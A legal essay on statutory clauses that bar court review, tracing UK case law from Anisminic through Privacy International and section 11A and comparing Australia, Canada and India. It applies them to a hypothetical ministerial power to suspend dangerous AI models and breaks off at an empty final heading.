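An American judge faced with a total bar on review can ask whether the Constitution permits it, but the United Kingdom has no written constitution. Its Parliament is sovereign, so it can make or repeal any law, and no court may set an Act aside. Yet English judges have long refused to let bodies with limited powers decide the limits of those powers, even when an Act seemed to allow it. They have usually done so by interpreting the Act on the assumption that Parliament could not have meant what it appeared to say.

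The leading modern case, the UK Supreme Court's *R (on the application of Privacy International) v Investigatory Powers Tribunal* (2019), traces the courts' resistance to ouster clauses to the 17th century. In 1669, after the Commissioners of Sewers had imposed fines that they had no power to impose, the Chief Justice declared that "there is no jurisdiction that is uncontrollable by this court". In an 1841 case about local taxes in Cheltenham, eleven magistrates had outvoted eight, but three of the eleven were partners in a company that owned property affected by the tax. The Act forbade anyone to take such a decision to the royal courts by any "writ or process whatsoever", but the judges intervened anyway. In 1910 Lord Justice Farwell explained that it is a contradiction to give a tribunal limited powers and also let it set the limits "at its own will and pleasure".

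### A compensation claim from the Suez crisis

Anisminic, a British company, owned a mining business in Egypt that it valued at more than £4 million. During the Suez crisis of 1956, Israeli forces occupied and damaged the property. Egypt then seized it and sold it to an Egyptian organisation, TEDO. Anisminic discouraged its customers from buying TEDO's manganese ore, and in 1957 it accepted £500,000 in a settlement. In 1959 Egypt paid the British government £27.5 million to settle British claims. A statutory body, the Foreign Compensation Commission, had to decide who qualified for a share.

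The rules required an owner and any "successor in title" to have been British on certain dates. The Commission rejected Anisminic's main claim because it decided that TEDO, which was Egyptian, was Anisminic's successor. Anisminic argued that a successor's nationality was irrelevant when the original owner was the claimant. But the Foreign Compensation Act 1950 provided that the Commission's determination of a claim "shall not be called in question in any court of law".

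The House of Lords, then the country's highest court, ruled for the company in *Anisminic Ltd v Foreign Compensation Commission* (1968). Lord Reid gave the example of an Act that let the holder of a certain office make an order and barred any court from questioning it. If someone objected that the order was forged, or that the person who signed it never held the office, a court would have to be able to check, because the clause protects only orders that the officeholder actually made.

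Reid read "determination" in the same way, to mean a real determination and not a nullity, which has no legal existence. Someone who proves that a determination is a nullity is not questioning it, because there is nothing to question. If a clause could reasonably bear two meanings, Reid chose the one that preserved the courts' jurisdiction.

Lord Reid listed several errors that make a tribunal's decision a nullity. The tribunal might act in bad faith, follow an unfair procedure, or do something it had no power to do. It might answer the wrong question, ignore a matter it had to consider, or rely on one it had no right to consider. The Commission had made the last of these errors by inquiring into TEDO's nationality. If a tribunal made none of these errors, its decision stood even if it was wrong, so the clause still protected some legal mistakes.

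Later judges removed most of that protection. In *O'Reilly v Mackman* (1982), Lord Diplock said a tribunal that mistakes the law must have asked itself the wrong question, so any legal error invalidates its decision. Professor Feldman, whom the UK Supreme Court quotes, thinks courts have used Lord Reid's speech in *Anisminic* to extend judicial review "well beyond anything justified by the ratio", the binding part of the decision. After *O'Reilly*, an ouster clause in the 1950 wording protected legally correct decisions, which had little need of protection, and perhaps some findings of fact.

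British courts have been much more willing to enforce deadlines for challenging a decision than total bars on review. Acts on compulsory purchase, for example, give a landowner six weeks to challenge an order and bar all challenges afterwards. The House of Lords upheld such a deadline in 1956 even against an allegation of fraud. This is hard to reconcile with the theory of nullity, under which an unlawful order never had legal effect, so the passing of a deadline should not make it valid. Still, if a British drafter wants to make AI orders final, courts are much more likely to uphold a short deadline than a total bar.

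### Hacking warrants and a secret tribunal

The Investigatory Powers Tribunal hears complaints against MI5, MI6 and GCHQ, Britain's electronic intelligence agency. Its members are judges and experienced lawyers. They can sit in private and without the complainant, and at the time they often could say only whether the complaint had succeeded. They review the agencies' conduct using the same principles the High Court applies in a judicial review.

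Privacy International, a campaign group, complained to the tribunal about hacking by GCHQ. The Intelligence Services Act 1994 lets a minister authorise "specified" action against "specified" property. The agencies had been relying on "thematic" warrants, which cover a whole class of property. A single warrant could allow them to hack thousands of phones and other devices in one city, according to the news report *Spy court challenge succeeds*. Privacy International argued that a class of property was not "specified" and that English law had opposed general warrants since the 18th century. In February 2016 the tribunal ruled against the group, holding that a warrant was lawful if someone could objectively identify the property it covered.

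Privacy International asked the High Court to review that ruling, but section 67(8) of the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000 barred appeals from the tribunal's "determinations, awards and other decisions" and provided that they should not "be liable to be questioned in any court". This wording resembled the clause in *Anisminic*, but Parliament had added "(including decisions as to whether they have jurisdiction)". It had first used a similar phrase in 1985, less than three years after *O'Reilly*, in a clause protecting an earlier tribunal.

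The High Court and the Court of Appeal both held that the clause excluded judicial review. In the High Court, Sir Brian Leveson saw no compelling reason to review a tribunal that was itself carrying out judicial review. Mr Justice Leggatt, sitting with him, doubted that the bracketed words could "make a critical difference", though he did not formally dissent. In the Court of Appeal, Lord Justice Sales thought the words did make a critical difference. Lord Reid had distinguished real determinations from purported ones, but Sales reasoned that a clause expressly covering decisions about jurisdiction must include decisions that get jurisdiction wrong. He added that a case in the High Court would bypass the procedures Parliament had designed to protect secrets.

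### Four votes to three

On 15 May 2019 the UK Supreme Court reversed the lower courts. Lord Carnwath, joined by Lady Hale and Lord Kerr, applied the *principle of legality* rather than treating the case as an ordinary search for what Parliament intended. Under this principle, courts assume that Parliament did not mean to override a basic legal protection unless it said so unmistakably. In an earlier case, Lord Hoffmann had said that a Parliament that wants to override such a protection must "squarely confront what it is doing" and pay the political price.

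The government tried to meet that standard in a 2003 immigration bill, which would have stopped courts from considering whether a "purported determination" was a nullity because of "lack of jurisdiction", "error of law" or "any other matter". Ministers withdrew the clause after strong objections inside and outside Parliament. Carnwath suggested that the drafters of the 1985 clause may have avoided such explicit wording because they doubted Parliament would pass it.

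Because the clause did not say "purported", he reasoned, "decisions" meant legally valid decisions, and the words in brackets added only legally valid decisions about jurisdiction. In any case, the tribunal had been deciding what "specified" meant in the 1994 Act, which is not normally called a decision about its own jurisdiction. The words in brackets might still make some of the tribunal's factual findings final, such as whether a complaint concerns a kind of surveillance within its remit.

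Carnwath was not persuaded by the argument about secrecy, because the tribunal had itself decided the legal question after a public hearing, on assumed facts. He worried more that a tribunal whose errors no court could correct would develop its own "local" law on questions that ordinary courts also decide, such as when GCHQ owes damages for interfering with someone's property.

Lord Lloyd-Jones supplied the fourth vote and conceded more to the government. Because the tribunal was a judicial body, he did not presume that Parliament wanted to prevent it from deciding legal questions. But he thought that excluding review by the High Court still required "the most clear and explicit words". He found it striking that Parliament had not mentioned purported decisions, when *O'Reilly* had made their importance obvious. The majority depended on his vote, so his narrower reasoning is a safer guide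 to what the case established than Lord Carnwath's broader remarks.

Lord Sumption, joined by Lord Reed, dissented. He said courts require clear words before they accept that review is excluded because the rule of law requires some judicial body to be able to review what officials do. He did not think the requirement existed to help the High Court "in some putative turf war" with other judicial bodies. In his view, Parliament had given this tribunal a "permitted field", a phrase from *Anisminic*, and interpreting the 1994 Act fell within it.

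Sumption thought Parliament had added the words in brackets to prevent claimants from evading the ban on appeals by calling an appeal a judicial review. On his reading, the High Court could still step in if the tribunal heard a kind of case the Act had not given it, sat with the wrong members, or was biased.

Lord Wilson, also dissenting, thought the clause excluded every kind of challenge. He reasoned that Parliament knew by 1985 that judges had stretched "jurisdiction" to cover ordinary legal errors, so it must have used the word in that sense. A professor who annotated the 1985 Act had concluded that the clause was meant to make the tribunal's decisions "wholly judge-proof". Wilson blamed *Anisminic* for "50 years of linguistic confusion" and rejected both Sumption's limited reading and Carnwath's.

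### Could any clause exclude the High Court?

The UK Supreme Court's binding decision was only that section 67(8) did not prevent the High Court from reviewing the tribunal's legal errors, so Privacy International's case could continue. The Supreme Court did not decide whether thematic warrants were lawful. Parliament had created a right of appeal on points of law from some of the tribunal's decisions, starting on 31 December 2018, so the judgment mattered less for this tribunal than for the interpretation of other ouster clauses.

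The parties had also asked whether Parliament could exclude the High Court if it used clear enough words. No answer won a majority. Four justices had already decided the case on the statute's wording, so anything they said on this question was not binding.

| Justices | Did section 67(8) exclude review of legal errors? | Could Parliament exclude it? |
|---|---|---|
| Carnwath, Hale, Kerr | No | Probably not entirely |
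| Lloyd-Jones | No | No view |
| Sumption, Reed | Yes | Yes, for a judicial body acting within its field |
| Wilson | Yes, with every other kind of review | Yes, for this tribunal's ordinary legal errors |

Carnwath thought that courts, not Parliament, must ultimately decide how much review the rule of law requires. He pointed out that Parliament had recognised "the existing constitutional principle of the rule of law" in a 2005 Act without defining it. He also relied on *Cart* (2011), in which the UK Supreme Court decided for itself how closely judges should supervise another high-ranking tribunal, and allowed review only if a case raised an important point of principle or for some other compelling reason. On this approach a six-week deadline is acceptable, but Carnwath saw "a strong case" for refusing to give effect to a clause that shut out the High Court completely.

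Wilson objected that this approach offers no "robust criterion" for predicting which clauses a court will uphold. That is a serious problem for anyone drafting an emergency statute, who would learn whether the clause worked only after someone sued over an order. Sumption objected more fundamentally that, because Britain has no written constitution above ordinary legislation, judges who refused to apply an Act would be treating their own decisions as a higher source of law.

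The two sides were closer than this suggests. Privacy International's barrister, Dinah Rose, argued, without attacking parliamentary sovereignty, that a sovereign Parliament needs an independent interpreter to ensure that others carry out its laws faithfully. Sumption accepted this up to a point. He reasoned that if Parliament sets legal limits on a body's powers, it must intend them to have legal effect, which only courts can give them. To exclude the courts without contradicting itself, Parliament would have to give the body unlimited powers, or unlimited discretion to define them. Sumption thought this possible in theory but said that "it has never been done". Carnwath said that he was not dealing with an open attempt to abolish the rule of law.

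### Clear words and enforceable limits

The main criticism of the judgment is that it defeats the statute's clear words. Wilson said that excluding review only of legally valid decisions "seems to me to make no sense", since nobody needs protection from a challenge that would fail anyway. Scholars and judges had long criticised the underlying theory. In 1992 Sir John Laws called it a "fig-leaf" that let judges correct legal errors without openly claiming the power to do so. Carnwath saw considerable force in this, and thought it "somewhat insulting" to call the tribunal's careful judgment a nullity. That view sits awkwardly with his own reading of section 67(8), which depended on the idea of nullity.

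The defence of the ruling is that legal limits mean nothing if no court can enforce them. In *Anisminic*, Lord Wilberforce asked why Parliament would bother to define a tribunal's powers if the same Act allowed the tribunal to exceed them safely. Rose gave the example of a tribunal that decided an unfair dismissal claim, which Parliament had assigned to a different tribunal. She also pointed out that the bar could hurt the government, because MI5 would have no remedy if the tribunal unlawfully ordered it to reveal an agent's identity. Privacy International welcomed the ruling as an "affirmation of the rule of law".

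The critics are right that an ordinary reader of section 67(8) would conclude that nobody can challenge the tribunal in court. But drafters write for readers who know *Anisminic*, and by 1985 they knew that judges would read "decision" to mean a valid one. If they wanted to protect invalid decisions too, they could have said so, though they would then have had to defend that choice in Parliament.

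The defence, though, does not fully justify the majority's decision. Sumption would also have let the High Court stop the tribunal from hearing an unfair dismissal case. The need to enforce limits justifies keeping a body within its field, but it does not show that another court must correct every legal mistake the body makes there. The majority relied on the danger of "local" law to justify that correction. This danger is a sensible reason for allowing appeals from an expert tribunal, but a much weaker one for overriding an Act that forbids them.

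### From a tribunal to a minister

The dissents relied heavily on the tribunal being, in effect, a court. The five members who heard Privacy International's complaint were two judges and three senior barristers, all independent of the agencies they were reviewing. Sumption wrote that it would be "absurd" to treat a clause protecting an administrative authority like one protecting a judicial body. He considered the right to have a court or similar body review what officials do "an essential part of the rule of law".

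A minister who suspends an AI model is not independent of the government and does not hear argument from both sides before deciding what the law means. Suppose a British Act lets the Secretary of State suspend the release of any model that presents an urgent danger, and a drafter adapts section 67(8) to protect the orders:

> Determinations, orders and other decisions of the Secretary of State under this section (including decisions as to whether the Secretary of State has jurisdiction to make them) shall not be subject to appeal, and no court may question them.

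The Secretary of State then makes the same order as the hypothetical American Administrator, suspending a developer's newest model and forbidding the developer's own staff to use it.

On the majority's reasoning, "orders" means lawful orders, so the developer can argue that the Act gives no power over internal use. It can also argue that the Secretary misunderstood "urgent danger", because after *O'Reilly* any legal error is enough to make an order unlawful. The speech complaint survives too, since an order meant to punish criticism would be made in bad faith, which is the first error on Reid's list.

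The structural complaint does not fully apply in Britain, because a British court cannot hold that an office created by an Act is unconstitutional. But if the person who signed the order did not hold the office the Act requires, the developer has almost exactly the case Reid imagined.

The factual complaint is the hardest to save. When an official's power depends on a fact, courts normally decide for themselves whether that fact exists, as the House of Lords held in *Khawaja*, an immigration case decided shortly before the 1985 Act. If the emergency powers Act required a real danger, and not just the Secretary's belief in one, the developer would ordinarily want a judge to examine the evidence. Carnwath's suggested use for the brackets could prevent that, even though the government's testers had switched off the model's safeguards. The developer might answer that the Secretary failed to consider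 something the Act required, an error also on Reid's list. That argument would be much stronger if the Act expressly required the Secretary to consider safeguards.

Sumption's reasoning would probably lead to the same result on internal use. He would ask what Parliament had left the Secretary to decide. That clearly includes judging how dangerous a model is, but not banning the developer's staff from using it. He also relied on Diplock's earlier statement that Parliament normally confines an administrative authority to the question set by the Act. His main reason for enforcing section 67(8) was that an independent judicial body had already reviewed the agencies' conduct, and that reason would be missing here.

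Wilson would presumably hold that the clause excludes every challenge, because the words are as clear for a minister as for a tribunal. He would then have to decide whether Parliament has the power to exclude them all. He accepted the exclusion of ordinary legal errors in 2019 because Parliament had given the tribunal "both independence and authority", and a minister has no comparable independence. He also saw much to be said for Carnwath's view that no clause can prevent a court from enforcing the limit when a decision-maker goes beyond its powers altogether. If the Secretary's order did so, Wilson might therefore refuse to apply the clause, where the other six could interpret it narrowly.

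These are predictions, because none of the seven justices had to decide a case about a minister. But little in their opinions suggests that any of them would vote to protect an order that plainly exceeds the Act.

A developer might still lose a lot of time. Privacy International obtained permission to bring its case in June 2016 and spent almost three years establishing that the High Court could hear it. A case about a suspended model would move faster, especially with this precedent, but even a few weeks of argument over jurisdiction could last for most of a 45-day order.

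A drafter determined to exclude review would add "or purported orders" to the clause and list the errors it covers, as the 2003 bill did. Judges could not then rely on the absence of "purported", as Carnwath and Lloyd-Jones did, and the court would have to decide the question it left open in 2019. Parliament included purported decisions in a 2022 Act protecting a different tribunal. To extend that wording to ministers' AI orders, a government would have to ask Parliament to vote openly to protect orders that the law does not authorise.

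## Ouster clauses since 2019 in Britain and other common-law countries

English judges have already enforced the 2022 clause, which expressly covers "purported" decisions. The majority in *Privacy International* had found that word missing from an earlier clause. But the 2022 clause protects a tribunal and still allows some challenges, so it is an uncertain precedent for a minister who wants to shield an order against an AI model from judicial review. In Australia, Canada and India, the constitution protects judicial review, so explicit drafting helps a government much less.

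### A clause written to answer *Anisminic*

Someone in Britain who disputes an official decision about immigration or welfare benefits, for example, can usually appeal to the First-tier Tribunal. The loser needs permission to appeal to the Upper Tribunal. If the Upper Tribunal refuses permission, the loser cannot appeal that refusal, but in *Cart* the UK Supreme Court let the High Court review such refusals in a limited class of cases. Section 2 of the Judicial Review and Courts Act 2022 ended this review by inserting section 11A into the tribunals legislation.

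Section 11A makes the refusal final and forbids every other court to question it or set it aside. It also blocks the usual ways around such wording by providing that the Upper Tribunal "is not to be regarded as having exceeded its powers" because of an error in reaching its decision, and by defining "decision" to include "any purported decision". *Reconsidering Ouster Clauses* (Murray, 2023) explains that this definition stops a judge from reading the clause the way Lord Reid read the one in *Anisminic*.

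The High Court can still consider whether the Upper Tribunal:

1. had a valid application before it;
2. sat with the right members;
3. acted in bad faith; or
4. followed a procedure so defective that it was "a fundamental breach of the principles of natural justice".

### *Oceana* and *LA (Albania)*

The first challenge, *Oceana* (2023), came from a citizen of the Philippines. A High Court judge had let her case proceed under the old *Cart* test four months after Parliament abolished it. The Home Office then pointed the court to section 11A. Her lawyer argued that judges may ignore even a clear ouster clause. According to *Cart Revisited*, a note in the *Cambridge Law Journal*, Mr Justice Saini called this an "ambitious submission". He accepted that the rule of law makes courts the authoritative interpreters of legislation, but held that it also requires them to yield to Parliament's clear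 intention.

Seven months later a higher court, the Court of Appeal, considered the question in *LA (Albania) v The Upper Tribunal* (2023). The applicant had sought asylum because she feared persecution in Albania as a lesbian Muslim. The First-tier Tribunal accepted that her girlfriend's family had threatened her but found that she would not be at risk if she returned. She argued that this decision contained legal errors and that the Upper Tribunal should have let her appeal. The Court of Appeal held that it had no jurisdiction to consider the alleged errors.

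Murray's *Ouster Clause Redux* (2023) sets out Lord Justice Dingemans's reasons. He stressed that section 11A leaves some review in place and protects an expert judicial body. The remaining grounds of review were close to those that two lower courts had preferred in *Cart*, so Parliament had chosen an approach that judges had thought acceptable. The definition of "decision" also dealt with the theory of nullity "head on".

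In July 2024 three UK Supreme Court justices refused permission to appeal. In their *Permission to Appeal decision*, they called it "hopeless" to argue either that the clause's wording was ineffective or that Parliament lacked the power to enact it. They distinguished Lord Carnwath's doubts in *Privacy International* because he was discussing a total ouster. Two of the three, Lord Reed and Lord Sales, had voted to enforce the clause in *Privacy International*, Lord Sales while he was in the Court of Appeal. But the 2024 refusal did not depend on the dissenting view in that case, because the court in *Cart* had already accepted that Parliament could restrict review of the Upper Tribunal.

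### What the exceptions catch

The exception for unfair procedure has proved more useful than *Oceana* suggested. In that case, Saini said that a claimant must show a failure "so grave as to rob the process of any legitimacy". In *Chowdhury v The Upper Tribunal* (2025), Lord Justice Underhill, in the Court of Appeal, was "a little uneasy" about that phrase and preferred to apply the statute's own words.

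Sadia Chowdhury, a Bangladeshi citizen, cared for her elderly uncle in Britain. Twelve days before the Upper Tribunal decided her application, her solicitors sent it a new argument that removing her would interfere with family life. Because of an administrative error, the judge never saw it. Underhill held that the High Court has jurisdiction whenever it is "genuinely disputable" that one of the exceptions applies, and that this case met the test. But the High Court could consider only the overlooked argument, and her other complaints about the decision stayed barred.

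### Does a precise, partial clause work where a total one fails?

The British cases are consistent with that conclusion but do not prove it. Unlike the clause in *Privacy International*, section 11A has exceptions and expressly covers purported decisions. The judges in *LA (Albania)* relied on both features, so their ruling does not show whether equally explicit wording would have worked without exceptions.

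Both clauses protect tribunals. Murray thinks the result might have been different if Parliament had protected a more "executive" decision-maker, such as a minister. The Illegal Migration Act 2023 could have tested this, because it protected decisions by immigration officers and ministers. It used words close to section 11A's to make their decisions to detain certain migrants final for the first 28 days of detention. Migrants could still allege bad faith or a fundamental breach of natural justice, or apply for habeas corpus.

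The Act is of little help as a precedent. A minister told the House of Lords that most of it had never come into force (Parallel Parliament, *Border Security, Asylum and Immigration Bill Debate*, 2025). An Act that became law in December 2025 repeals the detention clause (*Part 2 Asylum and immigration* of that Act).

If the drafter of the hypothetical British AI statute copied section 11A but replaced "Upper Tribunal" with "Secretary of State", the developer's speech complaint would survive, because an order meant to punish criticism is made in bad faith. The developer would need enough evidence to make bad faith genuinely disputable, which is hard to gather in the first few days.

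The factual complaint, that the testers had switched off the model's safeguards, would normally fail. The developer might still succeed on part of it under *Chowdhury* if it had sent the Secretary evidence about the safeguards and nobody had read it. The government would answer that what fairness requires depends on context, as Saini said in *Oceana*, and that an emergency leaves less time for reading submissions.

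The ban on the developer's own staff using the model is the most doubtful part. The government would call a misreading of the Act an "error made in reaching the decision", which the clause excuses. The developer would reply that the Secretary had made an order of a kind the Act does not provide for. Section 11A's exception for invalid applications leaves the courts some control over whether the tribunal can take a case, but there is no equivalent for a minister who acts without an application. A drafter who wanted the clause to survive would be wise to let the court decide whether the order was of a kind the Act allows.

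### Dissolving Parliament

The *Dissolution and Calling of Parliament Act 2022*, passed the same spring, restored the monarch's power to dissolve Parliament at the Prime Minister's request. Its ouster clause, section 3, has no exceptions. A court may not question the "exercise or purported exercise" of the power, any decision or purported decision relating to it, or its "limits or extent".

Those last words respond to the UK Supreme Court's 2019 ruling that Boris Johnson had unlawfully advised the Queen to suspend Parliament for five weeks. The court had distinguished between how far a minister's power extends, which judges decide, and how the minister uses it, which they may be unable to review. The government's *Commentary on provisions of Act* (2022) explains that section 3 prevents the courts from ruling on either question.

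In the House of Lords, the minister, Lord True, justified the clause by citing "the direction of travel in the case law". Lord Norton thought the fear behind it was unfounded, according to Parallel Parliament's *Dissolution and Calling of Parliament Bill Debate* (2022). Rishi Sunak used the restored power to call the 2024 election. The clause remains in force, and no reported case appears to have tested it.

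Section 3 stops courts from deciding the limits of a power, which comes close to what Lord Sumption said in 2019 "has never been done". It is still a poor template for AI orders. Judges had long treated the dissolution of Parliament as a political matter, and voters can respond to it at an election within weeks. No election follows when a minister switches off a developer's model, and courts have always heard complaints from businesses that officials have shut down.

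### Declaring Rwanda safe

The asylum legislation of 2024 used a different method, which drafters of AI emergency powers might find more tempting. In November 2023 the UK Supreme Court stopped the government from sending asylum seekers to Rwanda, because Rwanda might return them to countries where they faced persecution. Parliament responded with the *Safety of Rwanda (Asylum and Immigration) Act 2024*, which required every decision-maker, including every court, to "conclusively treat the Republic of Rwanda as a safe country". Courts could not consider any claim that Rwanda was unsafe in general.

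An asylum seeker could still offer "compelling evidence" that Rwanda was unsafe for them in particular. A court could delay removal while it considered the claim only if it found a "real, imminent and foreseeable risk of serious and irreversible harm". The Act also disapplied much of the Human Rights Act and defined "decision" to include a purported one.

A comparable AI clause would require courts to treat the Secretary's finding of urgent danger as conclusive. The developer could still sue and argue that the order exceeded the Act or punished its speech, but it could not dispute the finding by trying to prove that the model was safe. In the United States, the developer could challenge the clause itself under *Klein*, the Civil War cotton case, whereas British judges have no written constitution to invoke against it.

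English courts appear never to have ruled on whether they had to obey the Rwanda clause. The charity Asylum Aid challenged the policy, but the Conservatives lost the 2024 election and the new Labour government abandoned it. EIN, an immigration-law news service, reported that Asylum Aid withdrew its claim by agreement in January 2025. The Act of December 2025 repeals the Rwanda legislation as well. Political decisions therefore ended both immigration clauses before judges had to decide how far Parliament could restrict judicial review.

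### British powers that could reach an AI model

Britain appears to have no ouster clause written for AI and no statute that gives ministers a special power to suspend AI models. In an AI emergency, the government would have to use general legislation, and the two most obvious statutes allow challenges in the High Court.

The broader one is the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which allows emergency regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or national security, and existing law is too slow or too weak to deal with it. A model helping people attack hospitals or the electricity grid could qualify. The regulations can do almost anything an Act of Parliament can do, including confiscating property and prohibiting specified activities. They lapse after 30 days, or sooner if Parliament does not approve them within seven days of receiving them.

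The Act contains no ouster clause, and it requires ministers making the regulations to have regard to the importance of ensuring that the High Court can hear cases about them. It also forbids the regulations to amend the Human Rights Act, under which a court can strike them down. Since the regulations can contain any provision an Act could, ministers might still try to include an ouster clause. A judge would probably hold that Parliament had not clearly authorised this, given the ministers' duty to have regard to the High Court's role. Governments have been reluctant to use the power to make these regulations and did not use it even for Covid-19.

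The National Security and Investment Act 2021 lets a minister block, undo or attach conditions to acquisitions that threaten national security. Artificial intelligence is one of 17 sensitive sectors in which buyers must notify the government of certain deals. The Act also covers acquisitions of assets such as software and technical know-how. In 2022 the government used it to stop the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a Chinese company. A minister could block a foreign company from buying a British laboratory or licensing the laboratory's model weights, but could not suspend a model just because it was dangerous.

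A challenger has 28 days to seek judicial review of most decisions under that Act, unless the court finds exceptional circumstances. The usual limit in England is three months. British judges have long enforced short deadlines, so a developer should expect them to enforce this one. A short deadline is much less harmful than a bar on suing, since a company that receives an order can go to court the next day. But the deadline applies only to the challenger, and a ruling can take much longer. The government ordered the investment company LetterOne to sell a broadband business in December 2022, and the High Court did not reject the company's case until November 2024.

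### Australia: jurisdictional error stays reviewable

Section 75(v) of Australia's constitution gives the High Court, the country's highest court, jurisdiction over claims for certain orders against federal officers, including orders forbidding them to act unlawfully. Parliament cannot take that jurisdiction away.

In *Plaintiff S157/2002 v Commonwealth* (2003), an asylum seeker faced a clause that made migration decisions "final and conclusive" and barred every remedy by name. The judges held that a decision affected by *jurisdictional error*, meaning a failure to respect the limits or conditions of the power, was not a decision "under" the Act. This follows the reasoning in *Anisminic*, but in Australia the constitution also supports it. A clause extended to cover "purported decisions" would conflict with section 75(v) of the constitution and be invalid to that extent.

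*Kirk v Industrial Court of New South Wales* (2010) extended the protection to the states. A specialist court had convicted Graeme Kirk, a director of a company that owned a farm, after the farm's manager died when his all-terrain vehicle overturned. The court did not identify what safety measure Kirk should have taken, but a state statute protected its decisions from review. The High Court quashed the convictions and held that no state can take away its Supreme Court's power to correct jurisdictional errors.

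Even under a total bar on reviewing AI orders, the developer could therefore still challenge the ban on internal use, and an order made to punish criticism. The factual complaint would be harder to bring because Australian judges still distinguish jurisdictional errors from lesser ones. A wrong finding of fact is usually a lesser error, unless it is irrational or the statute makes the danger itself a condition of the power.

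Two later rulings would make it harder to limit review of AI emergency powers by subtler means. In *Bodruddaza* (2007) the High Court struck down a rigid deadline for migration challenges because it made no allowance for people with a good reason for being late. Britain's 28-day limit, which has an exception, would be a safer model. In *Graham* (2017) the court held that Parliament could not let a minister withhold from it the secret information behind a visa decision, because the court could not then decide whether the decision was lawful. An AI order based on classified tests could raise the same problem.

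### Canada: even a partial clause can fail

Canadian judges derive their guarantee of judicial review from the Constitution Act 1867's provisions on the superior courts. In *Crevier v Attorney General of Quebec* (1981), the Supreme Court of Canada held that a province could not shield a tribunal from review of its jurisdiction. The decision seemed to allow legislatures to bar review of other mistakes, and some statutes did so through what Canadians call *partial privative clauses*.

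On 30 July 2026 the court unanimously rejected that reading in *Democracy Watch v Canada*. The federal ethics commissioner had found that Justin Trudeau, then Prime Minister, broke no conflict-of-interest rules when he took part in two funding decisions involving a charity. A campaign group said the commissioner had made legal and factual errors. The statute allowed review only for lack of jurisdiction, unfair procedure, fraud or perjured evidence (Lu 2026, *Just Keep Watching*). The court declared the clause invalid insofar as it excluded review of fact and law.

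Chief Justice Wagner answered *Crevier* by looking at what "jurisdictional" error meant in 1981. According to *Jurisdictional Jiu-Jitsu* (2026), a post on the Canadian constitutional law blog Double Aspect, the term then still included most legal mistakes and unreasonable findings of fact, so a guarantee of jurisdictional review had to cover those errors today. Wagner also told judges to stop saving ouster clauses with strained interpretations. If a clause cannot reasonably be read as constitutional, the court must strike it down.

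This makes Canada considerably stricter than Britain. English judges accepted section 11A, which has much the same exceptions as the clause struck down in Canada. Canadian legislatures cannot use the constitution's "notwithstanding" clause to escape the ruling, because that clause lets them override only certain rights in the Charter of Rights and Freedoms, not the constitution's provisions on courts.

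The government had also argued that Parliament's oversight of the commissioner was an adequate substitute for judicial review. According to the Supreme Court of Canada's *Case in Brief* (2026), this argument failed because Parliament can debate the commissioner's conclusions but cannot determine whether they were lawful. An AI statute that sent each emergency order to a parliamentary committee instead of a court would fail for the same reason.

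A drafter in Canada can still address the standard of review. The constitution guarantees that a court can ask whether an order is rational and within the law, but Davies' *Canadian Constitution Guarantees Availability of Judicial Review* (2026), a law firm's bulletin, notes that the judges did not settle how closely the court must look. Canadian courts already accept an official's reading of a statute if it is reasonable, whereas an English judge would decide the meaning independently. A Canadian AI Act could probably go further and protect any order that was not irrational. A developer could still challenge an order in court, but it might lose an argument about internal use that it would have won in England.

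Lu points out that legislatures can still regulate procedure, provided they do not stop courts from supervising officials. A fast timetable in a named court should therefore be acceptable. A rule that nobody may sue for 45 days would be much harder to defend as procedure if the order it applies to expires after 45 days.

### India: review survives a constitutional amendment

India protects judicial review most strongly on paper. Its constitution lets people petition the Supreme Court to enforce fundamental rights and petition the state High Courts to review official action more generally. Under the *basic structure* doctrine, Parliament cannot remove the constitution's essential features even by amending it.

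In 1976, during the Emergency declared by Indira Gandhi's government the year before, India's Parliament amended the constitution so that new tribunals could replace the High Courts in whole fields of law. Seven judges of the Supreme Court struck down this exclusion of the High Courts in *L. Chandra Kumar v Union of India* (1997), holding that the power of the High Courts and the Supreme Court to review legislation and official action is part of the constitution's basic structure. The tribunals could still hear cases first, but the losing side could then go to a bench of two High Court judges.

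A total bar on reviewing AI orders would therefore fail in India, even if Parliament put it in the constitution. But the government could lawfully require a developer to begin at a specialist AI tribunal, as long as a High Court could review the tribunal's decision.

The guarantee still depends on judges being willing to apply it during the emergency. In *ADM Jabalpur v Shivkant Shukla* (1976), India's Supreme Court held by four votes to one that people detained during Indira Gandhi's Emergency could not ask any court to release them, even if their detention was unlawful. The court did not expressly overrule that decision until 2017.

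## Whether closing the courts invites abuse of AI emergency powers

Supporters of preclusion clauses can fairly question how much protection a legislature gives up by closing the courts, since constitutional protection for judicial review did not help India's detainees in 1976. But an order normally stays in force while a court considers it, so opponents can question how much time preclusion saves. There is a fair amount of evidence on how judges and officials behave in emergencies, though hardly any of it concerns preclusion clauses directly.

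### The case for keeping judges out

The best argument for preclusion is that a judge's mistake could be permanent. If a court stays an order and the developer publishes the model's weights, anyone can copy them, and no later ruling can recall the copies. Maldonado points out that a switch-off power works fully only on hosted models, which users reach through the developer's own service.

Even a small chance of disaster can justify a suspension. The developer in the earlier example loses $18 million in income over 45 days. Suppose the model would cause $1 billion in damage in that time if it is as dangerous as the Administrator believes. The suspension is then worth its cost if the chance that the Administrator is right exceeds 1.8 percent. Even a judge who was 95 percent sure that the model was harmless should leave the suspension in place, but judges usually ask which side is probably right.

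A judge can make that calculation too, because the test for a stay already includes the public interest. The calculation also leaves out the harm a suspension does to everyone else. Krikorian, chief technology officer at Mozilla, reports in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* that Mozilla's Firefox browser team fixed 271 bugs in a single release with the help of an early version of Mythos. Criminals can exploit flaws that a suspended model would have found, so a mistaken suspension can also do lasting damage.

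Judges also lack technical knowledge and would have a few days to understand test results that specialists dispute, but they can decide whether a statute covers internal use without knowing how dangerous a model is. When the facts do matter, the official is rushed too. In June the government presented its evidence verbally. The White House adviser David Sacks said that Anthropic had refused to fix the jailbreak, while Anthropic said it had heard only a verbal account of a narrow jailbreak. As Krikorian complains, nothing public shows who was right. A court could at least have made both sides put their accounts in writing.

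Litigation might expose secrets, such as a working jailbreak or the name of an informant in a foreign laboratory. But courts can examine such evidence in private, and the developer usually knows its own model better than the government does. The need to protect an informant justifies limiting who sees a document, but not preventing a judge from deciding whether the Senate had to confirm the Administrator.

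The last practical worry is that leading developers can afford to sue over every order. The prospect of a lawsuit may make officials spend another day on paperwork or, as Mendelson feared after *Sackett*, issue fewer orders. The IACL-AIDC Blog's *Thinking About Executive Power Post-Pandemic* argues that "a weak executive unable to act is dangerous to the common good". This harm is real, but nobody can count the orders officials were too nervous to issue, some of which would have been bad.

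### Relying on politics instead

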